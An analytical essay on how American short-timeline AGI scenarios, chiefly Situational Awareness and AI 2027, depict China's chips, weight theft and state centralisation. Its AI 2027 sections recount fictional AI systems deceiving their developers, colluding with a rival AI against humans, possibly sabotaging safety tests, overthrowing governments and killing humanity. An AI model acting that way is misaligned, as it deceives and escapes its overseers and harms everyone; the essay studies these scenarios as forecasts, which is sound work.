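# How American short-timeline AGI scenarios portray China's AI capabilities and decisions

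## What the scenarios are and what they say about China

A short-timeline scenario is a dated story of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within a few years, written as a forecast or a warning. AGI means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions and expected dates vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. It also cites leaders of AI companies who expect AGI within one to four years. Short-timeline scenarios start from the company leaders' dates.

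Most of the people who write these scenarios work in or near the American AI industry or in AI policy, and they write largely for officials in Washington. Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare the genre to defence planning. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the RAND team recommends that American agencies treat the early arrival of AGI the same way. This use in planning probably helps explain why China features so heavily in the scenarios, since such contingency plans usually involve a rival.

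Four works contain most of the discussion of China. The earliest is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released in June 2024. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported at the time that he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He argues that China could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms.

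AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the four. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It follows two fictional companies month by month: OpenBrain, an American company that automates AI research, and DeepCent, the Chinese company that trails it. DeepCent stands in for several real firms; Kokotajlo and his co-authors name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

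The other two date from 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028* in May. The paper describes two versions of that year, one with American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and one with a gap of only a few months. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, is an odd member of the group because AGI never arrives in it. It describes three ways Beijing might react once a Chinese company matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Its intended readers are American officials, AI policy specialists, safety advocates and researchers.

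### The vocabulary

*Compute* is the processing power, chiefly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which AI 2027 describes as single additions or multiplications. AI 2027 puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and says OpenBrain's new data centres could put 10²⁸ into one model, five hundred times as many. By June 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain also uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of an AI programmer and 25% for research experiments, so a company short of chips is also slower to learn how to build the next model.

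*Export controls* are American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They cover the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites reporting by the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes them as just a large file of numbers on a server. The model that Chinese spies steal in AI 2027 is about three terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, but months after the theft, DeepCent still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

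Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Such a model is called *open-weight*, and its maker cannot recall it. In one of the ChinaTalk scenarios, the Chinese company Z.ai releases a fictional open-weight model, GLM 6. A few days later, security specialists notice that it can find previously unknown software flaws, and by then the company can only wait. An attacker would still need racks of chips to run the model, because it has more than a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights file).

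*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods for training better models with the same compute, such as a new way of generating artificial training data. According to a RAND report, they are harder to guard than model weights because a company can lock a file in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Aschenbrenner thought that by the time of AGI, American companies' secrets could give the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, and that someone could pass on many of them in a short conversation.

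*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique, which OpenBrain uses to train its own fast models to reproduce what slower, more expensive ones have worked out. A Chinese developer might also use it on an American company's model by opening thousands of accounts with the company's AI service, collecting the answers and training on them. This differs from stealing a model because it requires access only to the answers, not to the weights. Anthropic calls the practice a "distillation attack" and says it accounts for much of China's closeness to the frontier, though Anthropic sells the models being distilled and so has a commercial interest in the issue.

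Only AI 2027 uses the last term, *research multiplier*, which measures how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which AI 2027 considers responsible for about half of AI progress. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, AI 2027 therefore estimates that overall progress is only about 5 times faster.

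### Why a lag of months matters

The *lag* is the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. A two-month lag, which would make little practical difference in most industries, matters a great deal in the scenarios because AI takes over the work of AI research.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early lead in AI could grow. Once AI systems do most of the research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are. The leading company has the best systems, so it improves them faster than its rivals improve theirs. On this view, any gap that exists when the process starts can only widen. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

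AI 2027 puts the multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research, at 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent in August 2027. If the two companies would advance at the same rate without AI help, then in one calendar month OpenBrain completes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic research and DeepCent completes 10, so the gap between them grows by 15 months' worth of work. This assumption is generous to DeepCent, since China as a whole has half of OpenBrain's compute at that point. In two months, OpenBrain completes about four years of ordinary research.

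This arithmetic fails if research reaches its limits. Kokotajlo and his co-authors stress that the multiplier is a relative speed, and that a company working a hundred times faster would reach diminishing returns, and then hard limits, a hundred times sooner. Once the leader reaches such a limit, its lead stops growing and the follower can catch up. So the claim that a small lead becomes permanent needs a further premise about how far off the limits are, or about what the leader does with its advantage before the follower catches up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, lists the ability to hold a lead indefinitely as a separate assumption from the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

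In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on China, Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that a lead of that length might be enough for a decisive military advantage. He adds that a government that found its AI systems hard to control might want to pause for six months in the middle of this rapid progress to work on safety. A two-year lead would allow that, but with a two-month lead, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety".

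The central choice in AI 2027 comes in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them and ask the company to shelve it. The argument against doing so is that DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and the AI eventually kills all humans. In the other, the company slows down and returns to a weaker model, and people keep control.

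If China were really a year behind, not two months, a six-month pause would still leave the American company ahead, and the main argument against pausing would be much weaker. The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. The two months in AI 2027 refer to internal systems, but outsiders can usually test only released ones. Companies use some models internally before releasing them, and never release others. From January 2027, OpenBrain holds back its best system to speed up its own research, so a comparison of released models would miss part of its lead.

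### Three assumptions about China

To put a Chinese company that close behind, the scenario needs three assumptions about China:

1. China trails mainly for lack of compute. In mid-2026 of AI 2027 it holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain.
2. China closes gaps by stealing model weights. Chinese intelligence takes OpenBrain's best model in February 2027.
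3. China centralises quickly. From mid-2026 the state pools researchers, data and chips around DeepCent, and gathers much of the hardware at one secured site, the Centralized Development Zone.

A shortage of chips leads Beijing to steal an American model and to pool the chips it has, and pooling gives it enough hardware to make the stolen model useful. The theft does the most to keep the race close. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write in their summary of the scenario that it worsens the competitive pressure by cutting into America's lead.

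The other works only partly share these assumptions. Anthropic strongly agrees about compute and describes Chinese researchers as world-class, but the shortcuts it describes are smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, not the theft of weights. Aschenbrenner is less sure that compute would hold China back for long. He thought in 2024 that Chinese factories might well make adequate chips in quantity within a few years, and that China could build power stations faster than America. He feared the theft of weights, but thought leaked algorithmic secrets were a more likely way for China to stay competitive. On centralisation, he expected an extraordinary national effort once the Communist Party took AGI seriously, while ChinaTalk's contributors consider a state takeover of the leading company's best model as one of three possibilities and disagree about its odds. Evidence against one of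 the assumptions would therefore weaken some of the four works more than others.

### Forecast and advice

Each assumption is a forecast of what China will do, so events can confirm or contradict it. The works differ in how far they distinguish these forecasts from the question of what America should do.

AI 2027 separates forecasts from recommendations the most carefully. It gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and states that the scenario is not a recommendation. The disclaimer also covers the happier ending, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote as the most likely route to continued human control from the same starting point, not as a plan they endorse, although they do think slowing down is better than racing. Situational Awareness mixes forecasts and recommendations freely. When Aschenbrenner writes that America must "operate under the assumption" of a full Chinese AGI effort,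 he is giving planners a rule that could be prudent even if such an effort were fairly unlikely. It is not evidence that Beijing plans one. Anthropic openly argues for a policy. Its two versions of 2028 are conditional forecasts, one in which Washington tightens export controls and acts against distillation and one in which it does not. The measures Anthropic favours would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

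The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so AGI could arrive some years after 2027 without proving the group wrong. They called their forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows" because it extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The scenario has China turn to a national AGI effort in mid-2026, within that period, although a decision by China's leader can't be forecast by extending such trends.

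## Situational Awareness (2024)

Aschenbrenner's essay came out about half a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that led many Americans to revise their opinion of Chinese AI. In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, he rates the best Chinese models of the time as equal, at most, to those of second-tier American companies. One of his examples is Yi-Large, which matched GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. He says an earlier model in the same family essentially copied the architecture of Llama 2, an American open model, with a few lines of code changed.

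Aschenbrenner didn't expect China's weakness in AI to last. He argued that China could make adequate AI chips at home, build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and steal the algorithms it lacked, because American companies guarded them badly. He thought the American lead could vanish once the Communist Party decided that AGI mattered. He compared China to Google, which seemed hopelessly behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

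### Chips and power

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could by then manufacture chips at 7 nanometres, an industry label for a generation of chip technology. Smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips, but these are hard to make without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Aschenbrenner argues that 7 nanometres is enough, because Nvidia's A100 uses that technology and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, according to public estimates he cites.

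*Situational Awareness* compares chip prices using Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre line. The 910B cost around $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's newer H100 was perhaps three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Matching one H100 would therefore take three Huawei chips, at about $51,000, so China pays two to three times as much for the same computation.

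He argues that even that overstates the burden, because Nvidia's profit margin makes up most of what its customers pay. He estimates that manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, manufacturing is less than 12% of the data centre's cost, and tripling it would raise the total by less than a quarter.

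This argument is about price, which only helps China if its factories can make enough chips. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that analysts disagree about how well SMIC's production works, and he calls the achievable quantity "a critical open question". He still sees a very reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years, partly because China could use all its 7-nanometre capacity for AI and import its other chips. In 2024 Huawei's AI chips also still used Western high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor.

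Aschenbrenner expects electricity to matter more than chips. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projects that the largest training site will need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030, which is more than a fifth of current American electricity production. American generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Over roughly the same period, he estimates, China built about as much new capacity as the United States has in total.

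Other parts of the same chapter weaken the point about China. Aschenbrenner considers chips a smaller constraint than power because AI uses less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. That spare capacity helps American companies, but his case for China depends on SMIC. He also thinks the United States could power a 100-gigawatt site with its own natural gas, using about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, if it relaxed its permitting rules and climate commitments. And he expects AGI will probably need a site costing $100 billion or less, rather than the trillion-dollar one. China's advantage in construction would then matter most after someone had already built AGI.

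### Secrets and weights

Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and he expected American companies to be years ahead in them by default. He thought the next few algorithms would matter more than usual because developers were running out of text to train on, and more compute alone would then stop producing better models. American companies were working on ways around this "data wall", such as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and artificial training data, and had largely stopped publishing what they found. A Chinese company without those methods would be unable to make better models, however many chips it had.

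*Situational Awareness* estimates that export controls raise Chinese compute costs about threefold, and that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. By these figures, leaking one year's worth of new methods would roughly cancel out the controls.

The evidence that *Lock Down the Labs* gives for poor security at AI companies varies a good deal in quality. The best of it comes from Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner considered perhaps the most secure of these companies. By his reading, DeepMind's own safety framework put the company at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offers even a chance against a determined major state. He also cites the indictment of a Google employee who copied AI code into a notes application and took it out as PDF files. Other evidence is weaker. He heard only from friends that ByteDance offered jobs to nearly everyone named on a major Google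 paper. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that China downloads all American AI research every night but describes this as an assumption.

In a footnote, Situational Awareness addresses the objection that stolen methods would not be enough because large training runs are delicate and require tacit skill, much of which engineers learn only by doing the work. Aschenbrenner agrees that this skill is necessary but thinks Chinese companies already have it, since they train large models of their own. In his view, they would lack the recipe, such as the architecture and the right balance between model size and data, which a short conversation can convey.

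Situational Awareness treats the theft of model weights as a lesser concern in the short run. Stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but if China stole a model able to do AI research, it could set copies to work on the next model, even if its own companies had been far behind. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the scenario that most keeps him up at night. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal such a model if that were its top priority, even if private companies made an all-out effort to stop it, and that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project.

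### Why he wants a lead of years

Part of the reason is military. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, packed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage.

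He allows that a lead of a few months might be enough for that. His case for a lead of years rests more on safety, since only a long lead leaves time for a pause. He doesn't believe a treaty could provide that time. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas a government that secretly broke an AI treaty might be decisively ahead within months. He wants the United States to secure its lead before offering China a deal, in which China would accept limits on superintelligence in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

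This argument only works if the country that builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues repeatedly cite the essay as an example of what they call the dominance doctrine. They identify confidence about control as the main difference between that doctrine and the view that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. A government that expected to lose control of the system would gain nothing by breaking a treaty to build it first. Aschenbrenner worries about losing control, but he treats it as a problem that a careful leader with time to spare could probably manage, which is why he finds the temptation to cheat so strong.

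### How this China differs from AI 2027's

Aschenbrenner thinks China might close the compute gap with the United States through construction. A stolen model could then put China level or even ahead, since it might build larger sites and take fewer precautions. Without one, China could have plenty of hardware and still not be a full competitor, which is why he puts laboratory security above export controls, although he praises the controls. In AI 2027, by contrast, stealing OpenBrain's model doesn't bring China level, because the Chinese company still has too little compute.

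Aschenbrenner doesn't give China a timetable either, whereas AI 2027 dates Beijing's turn to AGI to mid-2026 and describes the site where the state gathers its chips. The centralised programme he describes is American. In *The Project*, he expects the leading Western companies to merge into a government-directed effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps after the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated them. He says China will probably have started a formidable effort of its own by then, but he doesn't say who would run it or how. In 2024 he thought the Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", using slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will change everything. He expected American progress to convince it.

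### The forecasts after two years

Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No confirmed theft of this kind has become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that cites his essay, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the American companies, but this is a judgement, not a documented case. The lack of a confirmed theft doesn't refute his most important forecast about China, which is very hard to check because spies may steal know-how without leaving a trace.

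The forecast about electricity has held up best. Fortune (2025) reported that power for data centres was no longer a matter of debate in China, and *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, a news summary from the American manufacturers' association NAM, says that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But China hasn't become the larger builder of data centres. Energy Connects, in *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, gives projections that data centres will account for almost 7% of American electricity demand in 2030 and 2% of Chinese demand. At those shares, China's data centres would use more power than America's only if China's total demand were more than about three and a half times America's. Something other than electricity, most likely chips, seems to be holding China back.

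The "few years" that Aschenbrenner gave Chinese chipmakers are not quite over. But if Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models abroad on restricted chips, as reported, then chips made in China were probably not yet good or plentiful enough for the country's richest AI developers. The United States has also loosened its export controls, which Aschenbrenner didn't expect. Looser controls would let China buy compute that, in his argument, it makes at home. Philipp Dubach notes the loosening in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, and finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his political ones.

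Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models to fall a couple of years behind the leading closed ones as the closed companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post that graded eight of his predictions, marks this one clearly wrong and argues that the error also affects his geopolitics. That seems right. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, one of the methods he thought China might have to steal, and then published both the weights and an account of how it trained the model. If Chinese companies can work out such methods on their own, or learn enough from American models' answers, then locking down the laboratories protects less of the American lead than he supposed. R1 does support his footnote on tacit skill, since it showed that Chinese engineers could train a leading model.

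### Replies on Chinese intentions

Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the Communist Party intends. He predicts an all-out Chinese effort because he expects the Party to realise, as AI improves dramatically and investment soars, what falling behind would mean for China's national power. He acknowledges that Beijing might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but says only that he wouldn't count on it.

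Critics object that *Situational Awareness* leaves out what Chinese leaders say and do. The fullest version of this objection, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, responds to a different text with the same message, the November 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and a member of the commission told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's article found no evidence of such a race in the report's 793 pages, which mention AGI only when recommending that America pursue it. The article does not claim to have shown that China isn't racing.

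In a comment on that article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, whom he describes as a long-time China hawk, from a recent visit to Beijing and Shanghai. Gwern took these to mean that China was not racing at all. In his account, officials and investors expected to follow a few years behind and make the money, and nobody would risk a billion dollars on one training run without orders from the top. Hsu's own words, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, are less reassuring. He reported "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and he mentioned national plans for data centres and domestic chips.

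None of this contradicts Aschenbrenner's description of China in 2024, since he also thought the Party had yet to be convinced. Gwern relays Hsu's view that Chinese science does superb follow-up work once the government sets a clear target, which is close to what Aschenbrenner feared. They disagree about what America should do in the meantime. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, accepts some of Aschenbrenner's security proposals as easy improvements, but his title suggests the danger in the rest of the programme. If American progress and alarm persuade Beijing, publicly declaring a race could prompt the Chinese effort that the race was meant to beat.

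In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. In his example, it reaches AGI a year or two early, and China's leader realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and orders a crash programme. America could sabotage that programme, bomb it, share the technology or just enjoy a year of fast growth, and Gwern doubts that anyone has chosen between these. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal from a position of strength. But this depends on China recognising that it has lost and agreeing to negotiate, and he expects that in such a period each side would be strongly tempted to disable the other's data centres first.

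## AI 2027: what China does, month by month

China's main role in AI 2027 begins in mid-2026, when its leader decides to pursue AGI, and runs to about 2030. During that period, China's government has to decide when to steal an American model, whether to attack Taiwan and whether to seek a treaty. Even in the ending where humans survive, American and Chinese AI systems organise a coup that removes the Communist Party from power.

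### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from the present, drafted the months up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible, then added the slowdown ending as a route to continued human control. The Chinese decisions in the slowdown branch therefore had to fit an outcome they had already picked.

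AI 2027 also drew on tabletop exercises and outside comments. It was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups. The people who gave feedback included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens more in technical AI work. Some of the governance experts may well have studied Chinese policy, but AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the reviewers knew China well. The authors' short biographies don't mention any work on the country. Lifland came from competitive forecasting, and Larsen from AI policy and safety research. Dean was studying computer science at Harvard, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

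Kokotajlo has one relevant success, an August 2021 scenario in which he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips. But that forecast was about US policy, while the hardest parts of the China story require predicting what the Chinese government will do.

### Mid-2026: the General Secretary commits

In AI 2027, China doubles its stock of AI chips in the year to mid-2026, reaching the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s, but still has only about 12% of the world's compute. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. DeepCent is six months behind, already in the middle of that range before the state helps it.

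The General Secretary, whom the scenario doesn't name, has until now avoided a big push on AI because he prefers physical manufacturing, distrusts software companies and doesn't want China to slide into what he sees as American post-industrial decadence. He gives in after Party hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race towards AGI. AI 2027 offers little other explanation for the change. The only Chinese policy it cites at this point is state support for the semiconductor industry, which is evidence of his earlier preference for manufacturing, not of the change.

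Nationalisation starts with a system for AI companies to share information. At first they share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide the work, so that one site might train a new model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent.

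The state also begins to gather the hardware in a new Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which AI 2027 describes as the largest in the world. The zone has a huge data centre, with secure offices and housing for researchers who will move there later. The collective now uses almost half of China's AI compute. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations or sits in small clusters around the country. The zone receives more than 80% of new chips, and over 90% by the end of the year, as companies finish receiving chips they had already ordered for other purposes. It has enough power for the world's largest single cluster, but needs at least another year to get the chips for one.

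Beijing also considers blockading or invading Taiwan. Some Party members want to do this to cancel out America's advantage in chips, but China does neither in 2026.

### When to steal

Chinese spies already routinely pass on OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but OpenBrain keeps its model weights on a highly secure server. China's hackers think they can steal the weights with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, and waiting for a better one that they might be unable to steal by the time it exists.

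In AI 2027, Beijing could get a model that speeds up research more by waiting to steal a later one. An early version of Agent-1 multiplies OpenBrain's research speed by 1.5, and the latest version doubles it. Agent-2, which OpenBrain is training in January 2027, triples it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public and limits knowledge of its full abilities to about 200 researchers and 50 officials, but several spies work on the project, often under coercion, for example because they have family in China.

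In AI 2027, China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain, and narrowly succeeds. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft. Chinese Communist Party leaders have also understood how important the model is, and they order it stolen. One of OpenBrain's AI monitors notices an unusual transfer, but the whole operation takes less than two hours.

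The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. By this time the zone holds 40% of China's AI compute, equal to about 2 million H100s, and its operators have cut it off from outside networks, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Export controls have left DeepCent with chips of mixed types and often poor quality, which are hard to use together, and it uses the stolen model, Agent-2, to work on this problem. In AI 2027, the fix takes mostly effort and testing, which Agent-2 is well suited to, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

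### August 2027: two months behind

By August, China's share of world compute has fallen to 10%, while American companies hold 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. The US government has wiretapped OpenBrain's employees and caught the last Chinese spy, who had already sent China the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent now has to train its own models, and the US has just tightened its chip restrictions again.

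In August, AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. These figures are roughly consistent because OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent is moving at about the speed OpenBrain did two months earlier. That would keep the lag at two months even as the difference in ability grows. The lag is still two months in October and reaches three by November in the race ending.

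In AI 2027, the debate in Beijing is more urgent than the one in Washington. The doves propose another attempt to steal the model weights, perhaps by getting agents physically inside a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Beijing also pursues arms control because it expects to lose the race, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. American officials also consider a treaty but mostly prefer to extend their lead, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

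### How much compute the zone has

The summary page of AI 2027 contradicts the full text about the size of the zone. In the summary, the zone holds 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute in 2026, about as much as a single top American company. In the full text, the zone has 40% of China's compute in February 2027, or between 4 and 5% of the world's. By August, China as a whole has 10% of the world's compute, and the zone has 60% of that, or 6% of the world's. The summary's 10% is probably the figure for all of China. The full text is the better source, since its footnotes also give the number of chips (equal to 5 million H100s by August) and their power draw (4 gigawatts).

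The full text of AI 2027 states that DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027, but the footnote accounts for only 75%, with 60% in the zone and 15% at less secure sites for less sensitive work. If 75% is right, DeepCent has about 7.5% of world compute. That is a little over a third of OpenBrain's share, though the scenario usually treats it as half. This small difference makes a lag of only two months somewhat harder to believe.

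### The race ending

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash, and China joins Russia, India, Israel and European governments in demanding a pause. In this ending of AI 2027, the committee of company and government representatives that now oversees OpenBrain votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

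By November the General Secretary is desperate for a slowdown that binds both countries. He understands that the United States could use a sufficiently advanced AI to overthrow his government. He is also frightened because Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and the President agrees.

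The Chinese government, which stole Agent-2 in February, is now asking for a pause. The General Secretary fears misalignment, but China is also losing the race and so has more to gain from stopping.

By early 2028 humans on both sides are losing control. China's AI, DeepCent-2, recognises that OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-5, is deceiving the Americans, because Agent-5 is acting as DeepCent-2 would in its place. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese systems make the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots.

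In AI 2027, the two governments agree in 2029 to end the arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is meant to help both nations flourish, but it actually serves the two AI systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons and drones.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model that people can monitor more easily. DeepCent's AI catches up in ability by December 2027, but the company has much less compute. The US President has closed the main trailing American AI projects and sold most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has 50% of the world total, five times as much as DeepCent. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, and AI 2027 gives DeepSeek's V3 as an example, but by this point AI does all the AI research in both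 countries. American cyberattacks and the precautions DeepCent takes against them also slow DeepCent by about 25%, and by 40% in February 2028.

Beijing again wants a mutual slowdown, and this time it considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but do nothing. Engineers on both sides think they could check whether the other country was keeping an agreement, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to be seen to give in. AI 2027 explains why Beijing would want to invade Taiwan, and the slowdown ending mentions that it was already preparing to. China doesn't invade in either ending, and the scenario doesn't explain why.

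Beijing makes its worst mistake in January 2028, when the Party, out of wishful thinking, orders DeepCent to make its model safe with a method that seems good enough. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling behind, so it needs a quick method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one, and DeepCent has even less expertise in this field than OpenBrain had in August. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes much the same mistake, also because it fears falling behind.

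In February the President chooses to race rather than hold back or make a deal with China. His slogan is "We win, they lose", although China is already making vague threats of war. At a summit in June the American delegation warns that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offers to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run some American tests on their own computers. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that it could have sabotaged the tests, and the discussion ends there.

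A month later DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to OpenBrain's superintelligent model, Safer-4. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of the resources. The two systems then write a treaty for the humans to sign. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while Beijing hears only about the treaty, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want.

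Around 2030, protesters in China demand democracy, and the Party's own AI sabotages its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Similar events follow in other countries, many of which join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. AI 2027 calls this the more hopeful ending, but it is a bad outcome for Chinese leaders. As in the other ending, they sign an agreement with Washington that fails to protect them.

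### What the authors have published since

The notes later added to AI 2027 deal with its timing and don't revise its story about China. In July 2025, for instance, its authors moved their median date for an AI that could do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer to a year and a half later, though they kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The review can't test China's turn to AGI, which comes in mid-2026, but the slower pace suggests a later date for it, since Beijing's decisions in the scenario are mostly reactions to American progress. The theft comes 22 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, it would come after about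 34 months, in early 2028. The same calculation moves the General Secretary's decision to early 2027.

This is only a rough guide, because AI progress may not stay at its 2025 pace and a political decision may not be delayed by the same proportion. Still, it gives defenders of the scenario a reason not to call the China forecast a failure just because mid-2026 has passed. But if the date can move whenever AI progress is slower than expected, the forecast becomes harder to test.

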